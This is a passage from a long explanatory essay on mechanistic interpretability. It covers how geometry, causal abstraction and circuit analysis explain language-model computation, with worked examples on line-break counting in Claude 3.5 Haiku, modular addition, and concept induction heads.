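Suppose a model computes an easy feature of a text, whether it mentions a dog, and a hard one, whether it contains an odd number of negatives. It might encode the first as +3 or −3 on one axis and the second as +1 or −1 on another. Later layers can read both signs without error, but the dog axis has 90% of the variance (9 out of 9 + 1). Texts that differ only in whether they mention a dog are 6 apart, while texts that differ only in negation are 2 apart. The distances among the four kinds of text correlate at 0.998 with those in a model that encodes only dogs, and at −0.44 with those in a model that encodes only negation. A researcher who relied on these figures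 might conclude that the model ignores negation.

Lampinen and colleagues report the same pattern in trained networks. A network that had learned both tasks looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy task, and very different from one that had learned only the hard task. In some comparisons, networks trained on the same hard task looked more like networks trained on easier tasks than like each other.

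One cause is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and whatever they learn first gets more of the variance. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another cause is that networks can compute a hard feature in incompatible ways. XOR, for example, is true when exactly one of two statements, A and B, is true. Here are two ways to compute it with two intermediate units:

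| Input | Units for "only A" and "only B" | Units for "A or B" and "both" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | No |
| Only A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| Only B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| Both | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | No |

The first network gives "neither" and "both" the same state, while the second gives "only A" and "only B" the same state. Each network loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no formula can convert either network's states into the other's, even though both networks always give the same answers.

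Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers. This matters for meaning because negation can reverse a sentence's truth value without changing its topic. The distances between a model's representations of sentences could therefore mostly reflect topic, even if the model handles negation well.

Homomorphic encryption is a more extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In one simple scheme, the key is a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, we add it to a random multiple of the key and a small random even number. A 1 might become 303 + 4 + 1 = 308, and a 0 might become 505 + 2 + 0 = 507. To decrypt, we divide by 101. The original was 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even.

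A computer without the key can add the two encrypted numbers to get 815. Dividing 815 by the key, 101, leaves a remainder of 7, which is odd, so the decrypted result is 1, the XOR of the two bits. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 156,156, which leaves a remainder of 10, so the result is 0, which is correct because the bits are not both 1. More complete schemes can chain these steps into arbitrarily complex calculations. But without the key, you can't tell whether 308 or 507 encrypts the 1, and two encryptions of the same bit may be far apart.

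Computation can therefore happen without a readable geometry, but that possibility gives little reason to expect unreadable codes in language models. Calculating with encrypted data is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits push networks towards simpler formats. They still think analysing representations is useful because the easy features it finds affect behaviour, but they doubt that it can easily give a complete understanding.

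Interventions help only partly. Researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to decide where to intervene, so they may never test a feature that these methods miss. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the effects of others that normally contribute.

### Testing a network against an algorithm

If pictures of activations can miss a computation, we can instead start from a proposed algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. Causal abstraction makes this test precise. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with the task of judging whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces both match or both differ. The proposed algorithm computes two intermediate variables, B₁ for whether the shapes match and B₂ for whether the faces match, and answers "yes" if the two are equal.

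Suppose the first input is two triangles and two identical faces, so B₁, B₂ and the answer are all "yes". A second input has a triangle and a square, so its B₁ is "no". If we put this "no" into the algorithm's calculation for the first input and leave B₂ alone, the algorithm's answer becomes "no". Researchers then use activation patching to try the same swap in the network. They take the part of the network's state that supposedly holds B₁, copy its value from the second input's run into the first's, and check whether the network's answer changes to "no". The share of such swaps that give the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. If all of them do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

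This test is stricter than comparing answers. Suppose a network computes D₁, which records whether the shapes match, and computes its final answer, D₂, directly from all four pictures. Its answers are always right, but replacing D₁ doesn't change them, so D₁ doesn't correspond to B₁.

Real networks spread information over many neurons, so researchers first describe the activations in new coordinates and then swap the values of those coordinates. A common method, distributed alignment search, learns suitable coordinates by training, usually allowing only rotations of the original ones. The amount of freedom allowed matters, as the network with D₁ and D₂ shows. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be whether D₁ and D₂ agree. On the first input, D₁, D₂, B₁ and B₂ are all "yes". To change B₁ to "no" while keeping B₂ at "yes", we have to change both D₁ and D₂ to "no", so that they still agree. The network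 then answers "no", which matches the algorithm's output. With these coordinates the network passes every such test, although it has no separate step for comparing the faces.

### Any network, any algorithm

The same freedom lies behind the theorem that every network implements every algorithm for the task it solves. To prove it, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any reversible change of coordinates and require five conditions:

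- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to fit the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second condition, the change of coordinates can identify the input from the network's state and look up what values the algorithm's variables would have. Under the third, after any swap, it can move the network to a state that gives the required answer. The change of coordinates then carries out the algorithm itself. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) describes the same problem for logic, where every network represents every possible body of knowledge unless something restricts how a network may encode statements.

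Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such coordinates can be learned. With linear coordinates, accuracy on the matching task dropped sharply in the third layer of a small trained network, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With more flexible coordinates, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so that difference between layers disappeared. Even a network with random weights reached over 80%.

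The next test used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and short texts about two friends. In one, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it away, and the model has to name Juana as the person who receives it. The algorithm had one variable, whether the giver was the person named first or second. The two smallest models never learned the task, and the 410-million-parameter model began to succeed only after about 3,000 training steps. But with flexible coordinates, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size.

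However, the match failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. For an algorithm that copies the first picture in the matching task, accuracy stayed near 50% whatever coordinates the researchers tried, perhaps because even their most flexible method was too simple. The theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but not that anyone can learn them or that they will work on new inputs.

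Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that coordinates can mislead even when only linear ones are allowed. They looked in Pythia-1b, a language model that handles English agreement well, for an absurd rule that the verb is singular if the subject is a man and plural if the subject is a woman. They found linear coordinates in which swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the verb between "is" and "are".

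For example, suppose a model's state consists of two numbers, g and n. Let g be −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and let the model use a plural verb whenever n is positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" have n = −1, so replacing the man's g with the woman's leaves the verb singular. Now describe the same states by g and n − g, so that "the man" is (−1, 0) and "the woman" is (1, −2). If we replace the man's first coordinate with the woman's, we get (1, 0), which means that g = 1 and n = 1, so the verb becomes plural. Changing g while holding n − g fixed also changes n, so gender appears to affect the verb even though the model never connects them.

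The same thing happened with a more plausible rule. To add 27 and 64, a model might use a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B where this kind of swap had the predicted effect. But when they removed those two dimensions, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model didn't use those dimensions, but not proof, because models can compensate for missing parts.

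The geometry of the states helped to expose the mistake, which the intervention test had missed. In a genuine case, where the verb depended on whether the subject was singular or plural, the states for each kind of subject lay in the region that produced the matching verb. In the false cases, one direction separated the inputs, while a direction at right angles to it changed the output. Here one kind of evidence corrected the other, which supports combining the two approaches better than the analogy with software does.

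### Too many circuits

Finding a circuit first and interpreting it afterwards doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's activations fitted about 536 different interpretations in terms of logical steps such as AND and OR. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, both passed the intervention test perfectly, with 159 possible locations in the network between them.

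As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. These totals probably exaggerate how much the interpretations disagree, since two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection count separately. The networks are also tiny, and nobody has shown that language models allow so many rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

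They also consider whether it matters that more than one explanation fits. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants only to predict or control a model may be happy with any explanation that works. Someone who wants to know which steps the model takes has a harder problem, because choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments.

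### What representation adds

Geiger and colleagues accept much of the triviality result. If some change of coordinates lets researchers control a network exactly as an algorithm predicts, they would say that the network implements the algorithm. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training.

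These predictions depend on how a network encodes the algorithm. A network can handle arrows in place of faces only if its own processing gives "both arrows point up" the same role as "both faces are smiling". Coordinates that someone built to fit shapes and faces give no reason to expect that. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which locating a model's variables with linear coordinates helped to predict its behaviour on altered tasks. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two limits should still do so when the price is in Turkish lira.

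If we treat the network's states as representations, we can also say what the intermediate steps are about. If two of the inputs are about faces, the state that plays the role of B₂ stands for "these faces have the same expression". Suppose the network treats one pair of faces with different expressions as the same and gives the wrong answer. We could build the mistake into the description by adding an exception for that pair to the algorithm, just as we could with the "small" feature that was also active at "smell". To call the mistake a misrepresentation, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, even though it fits slightly less well.

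Geiger and colleagues defend this preference partly by appealing to compression. People look for short, general algorithms when they explain a skill, and learning systems may favour compact solutions for similar reasons. If so, the simpler description is more likely to predict what the network does next. The argument depends on how networks learn and on the assumption that the inputs are already about shapes and faces.

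### Comparing models without interpreting them

Because one network can support many interpretations, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask the easier question of whether two models use the same algorithm, whatever it is, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they estimate equivalence with a score called congruity.

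To compare models A and B, they create variants of each by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't change the algorithm. They then check whether two variants of A have more similar activations than a variant of A and a variant of B. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear formula can predict each from the other. They do the same starting from B, and repeat the whole procedure n times. If s is the number of times the variants of the same model are closer, the score is

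congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Each round has two comparisons, so 100 rounds have 200. If variants of the same model are closer in all 200, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If they are closer in half, as expected when the models are indistinguishable, s/n is 1 and congruity is 1.

Sun and Toneva tested the score on transformers they built by hand, so they knew which algorithm each one used. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sorted the list first, and two counted to detect duplicates. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, with different architectures and weights. Networks that used the same algorithm had high congruity. The average was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected partial similarity.

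They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 share one circuit for this task and that Pythia models of many sizes share a different one. Congruity was consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This is encouraging, particularly because the models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. But the families also differ in training data and design, which could make their activations differ even if the algorithms were the same. Using the method also requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, so it depends on circuit research.

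The theory behind the score connects circuits, representations and interpretations. In simplified notation, the distance d between two interpretations satisfies

(r − e)/(L + 1) ≤ d ≤ r + e + 2ω + κ₁ + κ₂

Here r is the distance between the models' representations. The term e covers how much their outputs differ and how far their layers are from matching those outputs linearly. L measures how strongly a small change in a circuit can affect the representations, and ω measures how much the representations leave out about the circuit. Each κ measures how much networks with the same interpretation can differ.

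Sufficiently different representations imply different interpretations. For example, if r is 5 and both e and L are 1, the interpretations must be at least (5 − 1)/2 = 2 apart. The reverse holds only for detailed interpretations. If each κ is 4, the upper limit on the distance between interpretations is 8 even when the representations are identical and every other term is zero. A description as loose as "finds the person who receives the drink" fits many mechanisms, so matching representations can't show that two models with that description work alike.

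The theorems don't identify the algorithm or what its variables stand for. They are also informative only when simple linear readouts capture what matters. For a network that worked on encrypted data, e would be so large that the limits would be almost meaningless. The bias that Lampinen and colleagues describe is a more realistic worry, because easy features could dominate a linear comparison of activations and hide a difference in how two models handle the hard ones.

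### Why, what and how

One proposal is that compression explains why a model draws certain distinctions, geometry shows what it represents, and circuits show how it computes. Geometry and circuits both belong to the algorithmic level of David Marr's three levels of analysis, so this division resembles his but doesn't match it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) also points out that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic level and the physical implementation, which makes it hard to assign a circuit described neuron by neuron to either one.

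Compression doesn't automatically explain why a model keeps the information it does. Counting the bits in its activations only shows how much it keeps. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) makes a related argument about surprisal, the number of bits needed to encode a word given what came before. A theory at Marr's computational level has to specify the system's goal, why that goal is appropriate, and the logic of the strategy for reaching it, and a number extracted from a language model specifies none of these. The studies of colour names come closer because they start from a goal, letting a listener recover the colour the speaker meant, and derive efficient vocabularies from it. Research on geometry can also supply reasons, as when Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months from the statistics of text.

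Geometry also doesn't determine what a model represents. Seven states may form a loop, but researchers know that the loop represents weekdays because they chose the prompts. Similarly, they label a circuit based on the texts that activate its features.

Marr's levels are more useful for sorting out disagreements. Researchers had reported different circuits for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found one abstract algorithm behind them, so the earlier studies had disagreed about lower-level details. The boundaries between levels are still loose, since the paper places this shared algorithm at Marr's computational level rather than his algorithmic one. "Why", "what" and "how" are good questions to ask of any explanation, but none of them can be answered by only one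 method.

### Does an explanation need parts?

Conklin and colleagues instead hold that researchers can explain a model as a whole, by what information it keeps and discards, without first dividing it into parts. Méloux and colleagues' results lend this some support. If many circuits fit a network equally well, choosing one may add detail that the evidence doesn't justify. Measuring the whole network doesn't depend on that choice, and it also avoids the risk of studying only the parts that are easiest to find.

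A whole-model account may be enough to judge which of two models is likely to perform better, or whether training is still changing what a model keeps, but it is much less useful for explaining a particular answer. In the example of the doctor and the unwell patient, researchers can't tell from the total number of bits the model keeps whether it represented the doctor as a man. To test that, they have to find and change a particular state inside the model.

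## What has combining circuits and geometry revealed?

Researchers can find and change a particular state more easily if they know which parts of the model write it, which parts read it and what shape it has. The most detailed study to combine all three examines a simple task, predicting when to start a new line.

### How Haiku tells that a line is full

Many documents, such as source code, old emails and court rulings, keep every line below a fixed width. A language model receives only tokens, without character counts, yet by the third line of such a document Claude 3.5 Haiku usually predicts line breaks in the right places. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how it does this.

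The main example is a text with lines of at most 50 characters. The current line ends with "also called" and is 42 characters long, which leaves room for 8 more. Haiku stays on the line if the next word is "tin", which needs 4 characters including the space, but starts a new line if it is "aluminum", which needs 9. The model must therefore count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

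In the attribution graph for the "aluminum" version, features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line activate features for how close the limit is. The closeness features combine with a "say aluminum" feature to activate the most influential feature in the graph, which makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely.

The researchers had first tried using only probes and patching, without the graph, and made little progress. They hadn't known to treat the line width and the current count as separate quantities, or that the model represents the width only at the tokens that end a line. The features were also hard to interpret on their own, because dozens of them seemed to be vaguely about line breaks. The differences became clear only when the researchers broke ordinary prose into lines at widths from 15 to 150 characters and measured when each feature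 was active.

### Ten features on one curve

Ten features track the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At 50 characters both are active, and their relative strengths indicate the count more precisely than either feature alone. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges, so the model's count becomes less precise as the line gets longer.

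A linear probe explains 98.5% of the variation in the count but, as with dates, the counts don't lie along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions hold 95% of the variance among the averages. There, the counts form one long, twisting curve. Activations rebuilt from the ten features alone follow almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. So the features divide the curve into overlapping stretches, and the model represents the counts in between by blending neighbouring features. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, so these pieces are less arbitrary than the fragments SAEs made of some other curves.

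To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers erased it from an early layer. Predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They then edited the count in the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. Making this edit in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

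The six-dimensional curve is a compromise between capacity (using few dimensions) and distinguishability (keeping different counts apart). If the counts lay along a straight line, with enough space between 41 and 42 for later layers to tell them apart, the vector for 150 would have to be enormous. Giving each count a direction of its own would take 150 dimensions, using up space the model needs for other things.

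A small example shows how this compromise produces ripples. Put eight positions on a circle, and suppose that each should have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the rest. Seven dimensions can achieve this exactly. With fewer, the best approximation keeps only the strongest patterns in the table of similarities, just as word vectors do in the case of the months:

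| Steps apart | Ideal | Five dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.26 |

In three dimensions, neighbours are hard to tell apart. Five dimensions separate them better, but the similarity then falls below zero and rises again. Haiku's character-count vectors show the same rebound, which the researchers call ringing and which appears as ripples in the curve. This derivation shows that a rippled curve is the best way to fit a chosen pattern of similarities into few dimensions. It doesn't show that training optimised for that pattern, although a curve built from simple waves fits Haiku's nearly as well as any curve of the same dimension could.

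### Turning one curve against another

Line widths form their own curve. To detect the end of a line, the model has to compare a point on one curve with a point on the other. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads do this. An attention head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and earlier tokens' vectors by another, and attends most where the results match best. In boundary heads, these matrices rotate one curve relative to the other.

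Suppose that counts and widths both lie on a circle, at 6 degrees per character, and that no line is longer than 60 characters. A width of 50 is then at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.87), and a count of 40 is at 240 degrees, or (−0.5, −0.87). Their dot product is 0.5. If the head first rotates the count by 60 degrees, the count lands exactly on the width, and the dot product is 1. For a width of 50, the scores are:

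| Characters so far | Score without rotation | Score with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 30 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.5 |

The rotation shifts the score's peak from the point where the line is full to ten characters earlier, in time to signal that the limit is near. The same rotation works for any width, so for a width of 30 the peak is at 20. If the count and width were plain numbers along one dimension, a head could only rescale them, and its score would be proportional to the count times the width. That product rises steadily with the count and has no peak near the limit.

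In Haiku, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25 before the head's matrices act on them, and close to 1 afterwards for counts slightly below the width. One such head isn't enough, because its output is similar when 5 characters remain and when 17 do. Other heads rotate the curve by different amounts, and their outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve for the number of characters remaining. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers predicted that the model must have others, and then found them. Correctly predicting unexamined parts of the model is a harder test of an explanation than fitting the parts already found.

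Several heads also combine to produce the count. Each important head in the first layer roughly estimates the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and corrects the estimate if the tokens are unusually long or short. Each head's output lies nearly along a straight line, but their sum is curved. Together, five of these heads explain 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97%.

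Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the expected next word vary along perpendicular directions, like the axes of a graph. "Aluminum" is at (8, 9), with 8 characters remaining and 9 needed, and "tin" is at (8, 4). A single linear boundary can therefore separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary gave a higher score to a place where the line should break than to one where it shouldn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors arise because Haiku can't always guess the next word. The boundary also doesn't explain how the model handles words that consist of several tokens.

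### Illusions and the complexity tax

The circuit also suggested a way to disrupt the model's predictions. Some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend to the characters "@@" instead when they appear. This makes sense in a git diff, a record of changes to code, where it may be useful to start counting from "@@". Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

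They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect and left a line break as the top prediction. A few, mostly from code, disrupted the prediction badly, and pairs that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more. The researchers compare this with visual illusions in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter. The comparison is loose, but the case is useful because anyone can count the characters in a line, so there is no doubt about what the model should have represented or that it went wrong. Few of the states discussed so far have such a clear standard of correctness.

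The features and the curves describe the same computation, but the feature description is longer. If ten features for the count interact with ten for the width, there may be 100 interactions to list. The geometric description replaces these with one rule, which is to turn one curve slightly against the other and compare them. A feature description can therefore be true and still make the model look more complicated than it is. Gurnee and colleagues call this added complexity a "complexity tax".

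The researchers needed both methods here. The features showed which quantities to look for and where, which probes had failed to do. The geometry then explained how the model subtracts one quantity from the other, which is hard to see from a list of connected features. But the geometric account covers only the counting. For the steps that depend on meaning, including the prediction that the next word is "aluminum", the researchers relied on features alone.

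### Two circuits or one?

Geometry can also show that two circuits are less different than they seem. One example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that two similar designs had learned different algorithms.

Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. To do this with coordinates, it has to multiply them, because

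cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

The Pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, with 12 at 0 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees, these are the midpoints for four sums that all come to 4:

| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 60° | 0.87 |
| 12 + 4 | 60° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 6 | 240° | 0.5 |
| 11 + 5 | none | 0 |

The first three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can work out the answer from the line the midpoint is on, much as you can tell which slice of a pizza an olive is on. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, like 11 and 5, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, where all the lines meet. Networks solve this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One Pizza network was 32.8% accurate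 with a single circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

Zhong and colleagues had good evidence that the Pizza and Clock networks worked differently. The Pizza network was less confident when the two numbers were far apart on the circle, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, and the Clock network wasn't. For single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula about 75%.

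Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, looked at the same kinds of network differently. Instead of interpreting neurons one at a time, they grouped all the neurons that use the same circle and examined the shape of the group's inputs. To a good approximation, such a neuron receives cos(u + φ) + cos(v + φ′), where u and v are the angles of the two numbers and φ and φ′ are shifts that vary from neuron to neuron. If the two shifts are equal, this becomes

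(cos u + cos v) cos φ − (sin u + sin v) sin φ

The two brackets are the coordinates of the sum of the two points, and they are the same for every neuron in the group. The neurons' inputs therefore have only two dimensions, however many neurons there are, and form a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the shifts are independent, the inputs have four dimensions and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

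Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two dimensions held over 99% of the variance in a group's inputs, and those inputs formed a disc. The Clock network was doing something very similar to Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks of the two designs gave similar results. A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side, formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all these networks carry out the same algorithm, a map from a torus to a circle, because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs flattens it into the disc.

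This is strong evidence that the original contrast was too sharp, but calling the two designs "the same algorithm" goes a little far. The difference between the Clock and Pizza designs was small but statistically significant, and one of the older measures still separated them fairly well on average. Some neurons in the Clock design also contained a trace of the multiplication the Clock algorithm needs. The claim about the torus depends on how much detail one is willing to ignore. On the disc, 11 + 5 and 10 + 4 both land at the centre, although the answers are 4 and 2, while on the torus they are separate points. Someone who cares about which inputs are difficult for a network could reasonably count these as two methods.

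The number of circuits therefore depends on the level of description. Many of the 85 XOR circuits that Méloux and colleagues found might merge if we grouped the neurons first and compared the shapes they form. A count based on wiring alone tends to exaggerate the number of mechanisms. But a count based on shape alone can miss differences, so a claim that two models use the same circuit, or different ones, should specify which differences matter. In the modular addition study, the geometry corrected a conclusion drawn from outputs and gradients, but the researchers could find the shape only because they knew which neurons worked together. Their results also cover only that task.

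### Heads that copy meanings

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied how models copy text, which is closer to word meaning than counting characters or doing clock arithmetic. An induction head copies one token at a time, as when it completes "Durs" with "ley". A model can't translate this way, because the French for "potatoes" is several words and the tokens don't correspond one to one. The researchers proposed that models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

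Research on reading inspired this work. People seem to read both by converting letters into sounds and by recognising whole words. Damage to the first route can leave the second working, and one patient with a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

To find the heads, the researchers gave a model random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They then repeated the random tokens, so that "waxwing" should come next. A head that copies single tokens should help the model predict "w", while a head that carries the whole word should also help it predict "ax", one step later. The researchers took each head's output just before the repeated word and patched it into a prompt where the first copy was missing. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of "ax", and ranked them separately for copying random tokens.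 Mostly different heads did well on each test. When a model was about to copy "windowpane", the concept heads tended to attend to the end of the word and the token heads to the next token to be copied.

The effects in this test were tiny. In Llama-2-7b, an older model from Meta, the best concept head raised the probability of the later token by only about 0.001. The better evidence comes from ablating groups of heads and giving the model lists of words to copy or convert:

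| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

Either route can copy English words, so the model still works when one is missing. Without 32 of its token heads, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase. Asked to repeat a sentence that began "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", it wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines". Two other models behaved much like Llama-2-7b. In the fourth, Pythia-6.9b, removing the token heads also made translation worse. The researchers suggest that the two routes may not have separated fully in Pythia because it was trained on much less text.

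The concept heads also carry meanings between languages. The researchers took the outputs of 80 of them while the model was translating "child" from Spanish into Italian and patched these outputs into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". For some pairs of languages, patching another set of heads could change the output language without changing the meaning. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar separation in Claude when they changed the language of "the opposite of small", but they used learned features rather than whole attention heads.

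### Looking where the concept heads look

These experiments show that the heads carry something like word meaning, but not how that meaning is arranged. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) uses the heads to study the arrangement through an old test of word vectors, in which Athens − Greece + China should give Beijing. On the ordinary activations of Llama-2-7b, the nearest word was correct only 47% of the time.

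A likely reason is that an activation also contains the word's spelling, its grammar and much else. Suppose that the first two numbers in a vector encode meaning and the third encodes spelling:

| Word | Meaning | Spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Athens | 1, 1 | 4 |
| China | 0, 3 | 1 |
| Beijing | 1, 3 | 0 |

Athens − Greece + China is (1, 3, 5). This point is 5 away from Beijing but only about 2.2 from Athens, so the test gives the wrong answer. If we drop the third number, we get (1, 3), which matches Beijing exactly.

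In a real model, nobody knows in advance which directions to drop. But an attention head has matrices that determine what it takes from a vector and what it passes on. Feucht and colleagues multiplied these together for each of the 80 concept heads and added up the results:

L = Σ OV

V is the matrix that reads from the vector, and O is the matrix that writes the output. Multiplying an activation by L keeps mostly what the concept heads would copy. This raised accuracy on the analogies from 47% to 80%. For capital cities, accuracy was as high as when the researchers gave the model five examples and asked it to complete the next one. The corresponding matrix for token heads worked better for changes in word form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Using all the model's attention heads worked less well on most tasks, so the gain depended on choosing the right heads.

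The relevant part of the space is also small, since the researchers could reduce L from the model's 4,096 dimensions to 256 without losing accuracy. This explains why the structure was hard to see. Earlier work on geometry alone had mixed meaning with spelling, and work on circuits alone had identified the heads without describing what they copied. Knowing the circuit gave the researchers a reason to look in one part of the space, which they chose before testing any analogies.

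The model only had to pick the nearest word from those in the same task, which is easier than picking from the whole vocabulary. The method also failed on opposites, as any method that adds a fixed vector must, and did poorly on some facts, such as which state a national park is in. The arithmetic shows that countries and capitals are arranged regularly, but not that the model answers questions by adding and subtracting vectors. To show that, someone would have to change a state within the 256 dimensions and check that the model's answers change to match.

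### From counting to justice

Both number studies had the advantage, rare in studies of meaning, of working with exactly defined quantities. Gurnee and colleagues could find their curve because every place in a line has a definite character count, so they could average the activations for each count and put the averages in order. In modular arithmetic, researchers can work out the shape before they train a model. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) predicts the arrangement for several tasks from their symmetries. In multiplication modulo 7, for example, repeatedly multiplying by 3 gives the cycle 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and back to 1. Multiplying by 2 moves any number two steps along this cycle, so the numbers should again form a circle, but in the cycle's order instead of numerical order.

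Nobody can do this for justice, because there is no agreed scale on which to place a fair trial, a fair wage and a fair share of a cake. They have something in common, but we don't know how many dimensions a scale for it would need. A researcher could ask people to rate the fairness of many situations and look for a matching curve in the model, but whether or not she found one, the result might be due to the ratings she chose. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their approach becomes difficult for concepts without a known set of coordinates.

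Bhalla and colleagues' method for reassembling curves recovered a curve for political bias, even though political bias has no natural unit. This suggests that a concept needs some kind of gradation for the method to work, but not an exact measure.

The work on concept heads seems the more promising model for abstract words, because it doesn't require knowing in advance what shape to look for. The researchers picked out heads by what they do, then examined the part of the space that those heads use. Researchers could do the same for "justice", first checking that the heads carry the word between languages, then testing whether the states they copy differ between a fair trial and a fair wage in ways that change the model's answers. This could show which distinctions the model draws. Mistakes would be harder to identify than they are in counting a line's characters, because people who understand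 the word "justice" still disagree about what is just.

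## How do models combine word meanings and adjust them to context?

A fair trial is impartial and a fair wage is adequate, so a model that uses exactly the same meaning of "fair" in both phrases will misinterpret at least one of them. A model also has to represent which noun "fair" describes, because "The fair judge questioned the tired witness" and "The tired judge questioned the fair witness" contain the same words but mean different things.

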